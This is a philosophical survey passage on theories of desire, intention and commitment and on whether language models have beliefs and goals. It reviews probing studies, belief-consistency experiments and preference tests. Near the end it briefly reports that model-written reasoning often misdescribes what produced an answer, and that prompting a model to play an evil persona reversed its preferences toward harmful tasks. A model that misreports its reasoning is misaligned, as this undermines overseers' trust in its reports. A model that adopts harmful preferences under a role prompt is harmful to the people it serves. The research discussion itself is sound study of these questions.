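Lewis used causal decision theory to say what people should choose, but not to measure what they want. Williams finds this separation odd, since a person could want A on balance, be able to bring it about, and rationally do the opposite. Yet a player who woke up the next day and couldn't remember what she had done would presumably hope that she had taken only the closed box. Williams also argues that the causal method gives little protection against Lewis's argument, which applies again to someone who is certain how outcomes depend on her actions, because both methods then give worlds the same weights. He considers a formulation by James Joyce that blocks the argument, but objects to it for other reasons.

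Williams would rather question what the voter can learn. If a real colleague told her that passing over Meane would be a loss, she would probably also become more confident that *hiring* Meane would be good, and her desire would rise with her belief. The proof requires her to learn only that one case is ruled out. This is a fair doubt about the example, but a defender of the equation has to show that such information is impossible, not just unusual.

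Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the equation with the thesis that a person should want A to the degree that she expects good from it. If fresh milk is good to degree 10, spoiled milk is good to degree −20, and she is 90% confident that the milk is fresh, drinking it has an expected goodness of 7. This is Jeffrey's calculation with the goodness of worlds in place of their value, so it is consistent with decision theory. It also avoids an awkward result of the original equation, which implies that someone who is certain that a small present and a large one would both be good must want them equally. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his thesis. If so, it can't settle whether desires are beliefs, since a Humean can say that a world is good because of what people want, and an anti-Humean can say the reverse. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality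 result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, raises a formal objection, showing that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

Other critics attack the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* calls this assumption Invariance and notes that Jeffrey and Joyce both accept a thesis that implies it. Invariance holds if one keeps the value of every world fixed, as Lewis does. But if one shifts the scale so that whatever is certain has desirability 0, the desire for A disappears when A becomes certain. A defender of the equation who relies on this shift has to say that the belief that A is good changes too, which is hard to accept, since a mother who learns that her son is safe doesn't come to doubt that his being safe is good.

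*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) shows that the equation and Invariance can both hold if a person's beliefs about facts are probabilistically independent of her beliefs about what is good. Learning a fact then never changes what she thinks good. The colleague's remark is excluded because it mixes facts and values. The assumption works for a complete description of the facts, whose value might well stay fixed as she learns more, but not for drinking milk, because learning that the milk has gone off bears on whether drinking it would be good. Bradley and List think the equation is least objectionable when restricted to complete descriptions, and they would expect Invariance to fail where facts and values are correlated.

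Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker's state of mind, as it would if "A is good" meant "I approve of A". The proposition whose probability has to match the strength of her desire then changes as she learns, so Lewis's proof, which keeps that proposition fixed, does not apply. Lewis thought this reply too easy, because for almost any desire one can find *some* proposition with the right probability. The proposal also makes it harder to see how two members of the department disagree when one says that hiring Meane would be good and the other denies it. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume they are alike in outlook, a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

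### Persistent goals

Decision theory gives every proposition a desirability and lets the agent recalculate whenever it learns something. But people who have decided to go to the dentist on Tuesday usually stop weighing whether to go and start working out how to get there. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, intentions exclude conflicting plans and lead a person to work out means, check whether she has succeeded, and try again if not.

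Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a logic to capture these roles. They meant it both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Its central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

- it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- it has chosen that *p* be true later;
- it will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

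An intention to do something is a persistent goal of having done it and of having believed, just beforehand, that one was about to do it.

This resembles Velleman's suggestion that desire aims at the attainable. On both accounts, a man running for the last train loses his desire or goal when he learns that the train has gone. But Velleman is describing what a desire must respond to, and he doesn't rule out other reasons for losing one. If the man stops running because he would rather have another drink, Velleman can say that he wanted to catch the train and then stopped wanting to. By the definition above, he never had a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to depend on a further condition. If the man is hurrying home for his daughter's play, he may give up the goal of catching the train when he hears that the play has been cancelled. This is more realistic, but the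 definition predicts something only if the designer states the conditions in advance, because one could always invent a condition afterwards to fit whatever made someone give up.

Persistence also helps with the side-effect problem. A woman chooses to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, whatever is true in all the futures an agent has chosen is one of its goals, and an agent can choose only among futures it believes possible. Every future she chooses therefore includes pain, so pain counts as one of her goals. But she doesn't intend to be in pain, and the goal doesn't persist, because she wouldn't go on seeking pain if the filling turned out to be painless.

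Suppose she learns in the waiting room that the dentist uses a good anaesthetic. She stops choosing futures that include pain, although she has not had any pain and knows that she still could. So pain was a goal but not a persistent one. She goes on choosing to have the tooth filled.

If nobody tells her about the anaesthetic, the definition gives a worse result. Whether a goal is persistent depends on what the agent goes on to do. Because she expects the pain until the drilling starts, she keeps choosing it until then, and it meets the definition. It would be better to ask what she *would* do if she learned that the filling wouldn't hurt, much as taking away the mirrors would show what John wanted from his newspaper stand.

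Jeffrey's theory doesn't count the pain of having a tooth filled as a goal, because the pain lowers the value of the worlds that contain it. But the drilling lowers their value too, and the patient does intend the drilling, as her means of getting the tooth filled. If the drill broke, she would want the dentist to find another. Desirability alone doesn't distinguish a means she dislikes from a side effect she dislikes. Brandom faces a version of this problem because he holds that anyone committed to choosing an outcome is committed to choosing what it entails. He can answer that she acknowledges the pain as a prediction, "It will hurt", and the filling as an intention, "I shall have it filled".

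### Commitments between software agents

A company can give its own book-buying program persistent goals, but it cannot easily find out whether another company's bookselling program has them. This became a practical problem in the 1990s, when designers of communication languages for software agents defined messages by the sender's mental states. To inform another agent that *p*, for instance, a program had to believe *p*. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody could check whether a program complied without looking inside it, which competitors will not usually allow.

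Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. Such a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result:

C(shop, buyer, the buyer pays £12, the shop sends the book)

The shop creates this commitment when it makes the offer. Once the buyer pays, the shop owes her the book unconditionally, and it discharges the commitment by sending the book. The buyer may release the shop or transfer her claim to someone else, and the shop may hand the job to a warehouse. A record of messages, payments and deliveries is enough to determine the commitment's status at each point, whatever the shop's program believes or wants.

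Cohen and Levesque also offer a preliminary account of interpersonal commitments, in which one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another's. Their account begins with private states, so if the shop's program changes its goals, those states may no longer commit it to sending the book. In Singh's model, the program still owes the book, so commitments in his model are closer to promises than to Brandom's practical commitments.

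A shop also makes claims, such as that the book is a first edition, and a model of a claim has to include more than a debtor and a creditor. In *Fallacies* (1970), the logician Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in a formal dialogue a public store of commitments. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Rodger Kibble applied Brandom's ideas about commitment and scorekeeping to communication between agents. Suppose the buyer's program points out that the title page reads "third printing", and the shop can neither give a reason for its claim nor refer the buyer to the dealer who supplied the book. On Brandom's model, the shop then loses its entitlement to the claim but is still committed to it.

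Such a record depends on which inferences it includes. Suppose the buyer's program includes the fact that first editions of this book appeared in 1951, and the shop's program doesn't. The buyer will record the shop as committed to the claim that the book was printed in 1951, but the shop won't. Brandom's account has no official scorer to settle the matter, but the designers of a marketplace can supply one by agreeing on a list of inferences in advance. Anyone can then check the record, but it no longer contains the differences in perspective that Brandom hoped would explain what claims are about.

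The models therefore give an outsider different things to check about the shop.

| Model | What an outsider can check | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's desirability | Whether the shop's choices fit some consistent set of probabilities and desirabilities | Which results it is pursuing and which it merely accepts |
| Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals | Whether the shop keeps trying after a setback, and, given access to its program, when it is designed to stop | How much one goal matters compared with another |
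| Singh's social commitments | Whether the shop sent the book after the buyer paid | Whether it ever meant to send it |
| Brandom's scorekeeping | Whether its claims conflict by the agreed inferences, and whether it answered challenges | Whether the claims guide what it does |

Even a complete record of an agent's choices would not determine a single pair of probabilities and desirabilities in Jeffrey's theory. Hájek and Pettit point out that several pairs can represent the same agent equally well. If the shop uses a cheap courier, it may think that parcels seldom go missing, or it may not much mind when they do, and we may not be able to tell from its choices exactly how far each is true.

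A buyer deciding whether to pay a shop for a book wants to know what the shop will do, and a list of its commitments helps only if the shop has usually kept them. If she pays and the book doesn't arrive, she can show what the shop owes her without knowing anything about its goals.

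## Ascribing beliefs and goals to language models

The program that sells the book may now be a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues and then, usually, to follow instructions. Nobody writes a list of persistent goals into such a model. Anyone who wants to know what it believes or is trying to do has to infer this from its behaviour or internal activity.

### A log of attitudes

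Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. A system using the concepts *kill* and *humans* may be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so researchers need to know the proposition as well as the active concepts. They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that represents a war may believe that one has begun or aim to start one.

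Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes and their contents. His sample log, which has the same structure as the story of the man and his watch, describes a chess program with the goal of winning. The program judges, with 80% confidence, that moving its queen to f8 will win, so it acquires the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also record which attitudes gave rise to which others.

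No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time. This leaves out most of what Brandom would include in the system's score, but keeps what is likely to affect what the system does next.

To fill in the log, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers groups the main theories by two principles. On the information principle, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present. On the use principle, a state's content depends on what it leads the system to do or infer. He notes that inferentialist theories, including Brandom's, rely on the use principle, and that many philosophers now combine the two. But a log based on the inferences a system actually draws would record what Brandom calls the system's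 conception, rather than the concept that determines which inferences are correct.

Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the network's internal activity whether a square held a black tile. When they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the board the altered activity represented. They could train the probe because they knew the state of the board, but nobody has a similar independent record of a system's goals. Many models write out their reasoning, including goals, before they answer, but Chalmers warns that this text often misdescribes what produced the answer.

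Chalmers also allows for attitudes that may not be propositional. A mouse's mental map represents the world without being built like a sentence, an intention may be an attitude to an action, and worship may be an attitude to a thing. He would include them all as "generalized propositional attitudes", though he admits that the name doesn't fit well when the object isn't a proposition. But Sinhababu's examples suggest that a log listing only the thing a system wanted would not be enough to predict what the system would do with it.

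### Predicting decisions from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether it helps to ascribe beliefs to a model without looking inside it. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case they asked for a numerical probability, two rougher estimates of likelihood and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

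Most of the decisions had stated payoffs. For example, a bet might win two points if the patient has the disease and lose one point if not, so it is worth taking if the probability of disease is above one third. In another version, the model was told to screen the patient if the probability was at least 33.3%, and in a third, it was told that missing a case was twice as bad as testing a healthy patient. A model that gives the disease a probability of 0.4 should answer yes in all three versions, and one that gives it 0.2 should answer no.

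Smolin and Wilder then used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and predicted the remaining answers from it. They required that a higher number always make a "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second number for each case made almost no difference. The predictions for the best models also stayed accurate for a kind of payoff or an area left out when fitting the statistical model.

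This is good evidence of belief on a dispositional account. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version. On his account, someone who believes *p* is disposed to do what would usually get her what she wants, whatever that may be, provided that *p* and the rest of her beliefs are true. Smolin and Wilder in effect vary the desires while keeping the patient the same, and the strong models' decisions change as this account predicts. But the prompts supply the payoffs, so the result doesn't show that a model wants anything of its own. The decisions were also single choices between printed options, and no screening followed from them.

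The study also bears on Brandom's two tests for acknowledging a commitment, asserting the claim and using it as a premise. For the strongest models, the two agree so closely that the stated probability alone has over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Some weaker models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder think such models may still have a single degree of belief that they express on different scales, and they don't rule out that caution about bets is rational. A speaker committed to a probability of 0.4 who turned down a favourable bet would owe an explanation. The experiment measures how often a model's answers conflict, but not whether the model treats a conflict as something it has to correct.

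It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so a degree of belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

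### Whether anyone holds a model to its claims

A model that puts a patient's risk at 40% and recommends a test seems to have made a claim and drawn a conclusion from it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that it has done neither. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To undertake a commitment, one must belong to a practice whose members assess each other, can challenge and sanction each other, and bear the consequences of losing an entitlement.
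2. When a person uses a language model, only people decide whether an output is correct, and only people answer for acting on it.
3. So the model undertakes no commitments, however capable it is.

On this view, a model makes no mistake when it invents a fact, because it never had the entitlement the reader looked for. Fenoglio calls the test for having commitments "positional", meaning that a model cannot pass it by performing better. Similarly, someone who is not a judge cannot pass sentence, even if they know the law better than any judge.

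The obvious reply is that users do keep score on models. If a buyer challenges a model's claim that a book is a first edition, the model will give a reason or withdraw the claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's notions to model-written text to measure when the wording is stronger than the evidence behind it. Overstatement matters because readers will use the overstated claim as a premise. But the paper adds that the speaker will never be accountable for the conclusions readers draw, which is close to Fenoglio's point.

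Whether the reply works depends on what "accountable" means. If it is enough that others attribute commitments to a model and challenge it, models are already accountable. Users can even sanction a model mildly by no longer trusting what it says. Brandom would require more, since people also attribute beliefs to dogs, and he regards those beliefs as derivative. But a dog can't give a reason when challenged, whereas a model at least produces the right words.

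If accountability requires bearing the consequences, Fenoglio has a stronger case. When a model's claim about a book turns out to be false, the shop may have to refund the buyer, but the model loses nothing. But I doubt that Brandom's theory requires speakers to bear such consequences. In his model of conversation, losing an entitlement is a change in the score, whether or not the speaker minds losing it.

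A more serious difficulty for the reply is that a score has to belong to someone. A person who contradicts on Tuesday what they said on Monday has to answer for the conflict, but a model that starts a new conversation with no record of the last one has nothing to answer for. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that it may not even give the same probability as before. Its commitments, if it has any, would mostly end with the conversation. Designers could change this by giving a model a lasting record that others can hold it to. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this kind of position.

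Other models may also keep score. Suppose one model sells books, another buys them, and the buyer stops trusting a seller whose claims conflict. Fenoglio says that an exchange between programs has effects but no communicative standing unless a person eventually takes it up. This assumes that only people can take up a claim, which is the question at issue. Brandom thinks a community of speakers needs no outside interpreter, so the case for counting the two models as scorekeepers would depend on whether they really treat each other as having commitments and entitlements or only follow a trading protocol that people wrote.

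### Taking premises to support a conclusion

A scorekeeper has to work out what follows from a claim, so a system must be able to make inferences to keep score. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate one thought with another.

Accounts of inference differ in how much they require of the thinker. According to Paul Boghossian, a person infers a conclusion only if she *takes* her premises to support it, and this is why others can hold her responsible for reasoning badly. His condition fits well with Brandom's emphasis on responsibility. It would lead to Lewis Carroll's regress if taking were just believing a further premise, but Boghossian denies that taking requires a thought about one's own thoughts. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum drop the condition and require only that a rule built into the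 mind leads from one thought to another because of their logical form. This would exclude Brandom's step from "west" to "east" unless the thinker had a further premise. Cameron Buckner requires even less. Some lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed, and he counts it as inference when a lioness judges that a new situation is similar enough.

Gottlieb and colleagues ask what can change a transition between thoughts, without choosing between these accounts. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that poison caused the sickness. Reasons don't break the association, but repeated exposure without the sickness does, and so does pairing the smell with something pleasant. They argue that language models change only in these two ways. Further training on text weakens a link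 between words that no longer occur together, and training on human ratings attaches a reward or penalty to a response.

Chatting with a model is the hard case for them, because telling it that Baltimore is not in Texas looks like giving it a reason. They reply that a reason can influence a thinker only if she believes it. If a model has beliefs, they are in its weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and chatting doesn't change the weights.

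The reply is too hasty, because at the start of their paper they count active judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and Chalmers places active judgements in a network's temporary activity, not in its weights. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and act on its conclusion even though she will remember none of it tomorrow. Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning within a conversation affected a model's estimates and decisions together while its weights stayed the same. The earlier text might have produced both effects by association, so this doesn't prove that the model inferred anything. A better test would be to tell the model that one premise is false and see whether it gives up only the conclusions that depend on that premise.

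### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents to have both beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein address the question by examining models' internal representations and dispositions to act. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Goldstein and Levinstein find it plausible that models represent the world, but inconclusive whether those representations amount to beliefs and desires.

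Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing Smith's definition. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted other choices, which had not been used to build them, with 94% accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

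| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) or "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference, even when the gap between the two outcomes was large. On Smith's definition, a model that wants a thousand people to live and believes that a better essay would save them should write a better essay. The models could write better essays, since a simple appeal improved their work. The result counts against ascribing that desire to them if they had the belief. The experiment didn't check whether they did, and a model may well doubt that a sponsor will save a thousand lives because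 of an essay. The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't simply ignore what was at stake, but they had probably been trained not to help such causes.

It would also help to know how people do on the same test. Someone who ranks one charity above another may not write a noticeably better essay for the charity they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman add that they could not afford to test the latest models.

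If the models' rankings aren't desires, Velleman's account suggests that they might be opinions about value, since a person can judge one outcome better than another without regarding either as something to be made true. Or perhaps they are only the answers that such questions usually get. Wishing is a less likely explanation, because a wish tends to become a desire when someone offers a way to fulfil it, and the competition offered one. Velleman's account also suggests a further experiment if a model's effort did depend on the outcome. Researchers could tell the model that the money had already been paid, and an attitude that aims at the attainable should then stop affecting the work.

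Other evidence gives more support to ascribing desires to models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave models pairs of tasks and let them choose which to carry out. They trained a probe to predict these preferences from the models' internal activity, which partly answers Chalmers's worry that nobody has an independent record of goals to train a probe on. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they also moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening the predictive pattern on one task and weakening it on the other. So something inside the model represents how favourable a task is and helps to cause the choice.

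Smith requires a desire not only to cause choices but also to combine with beliefs about means. A model would show this combination by working harder to get an outcome it prefers, but not by choosing a task because it ranks higher. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly measures choice, effort and performance separately. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that had a similarly divided result. Models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

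The preferences that Gilg and colleagues found also change with the character a model is playing. By default, the probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but prompting Gemma to be evil reversed the order. Velleman's distinction between desiring and imagining raises the question of whether a model in that role wants to do harm or is only acting out an imagined desire to. The difference may not matter to someone who gives the model a task until the role ends.
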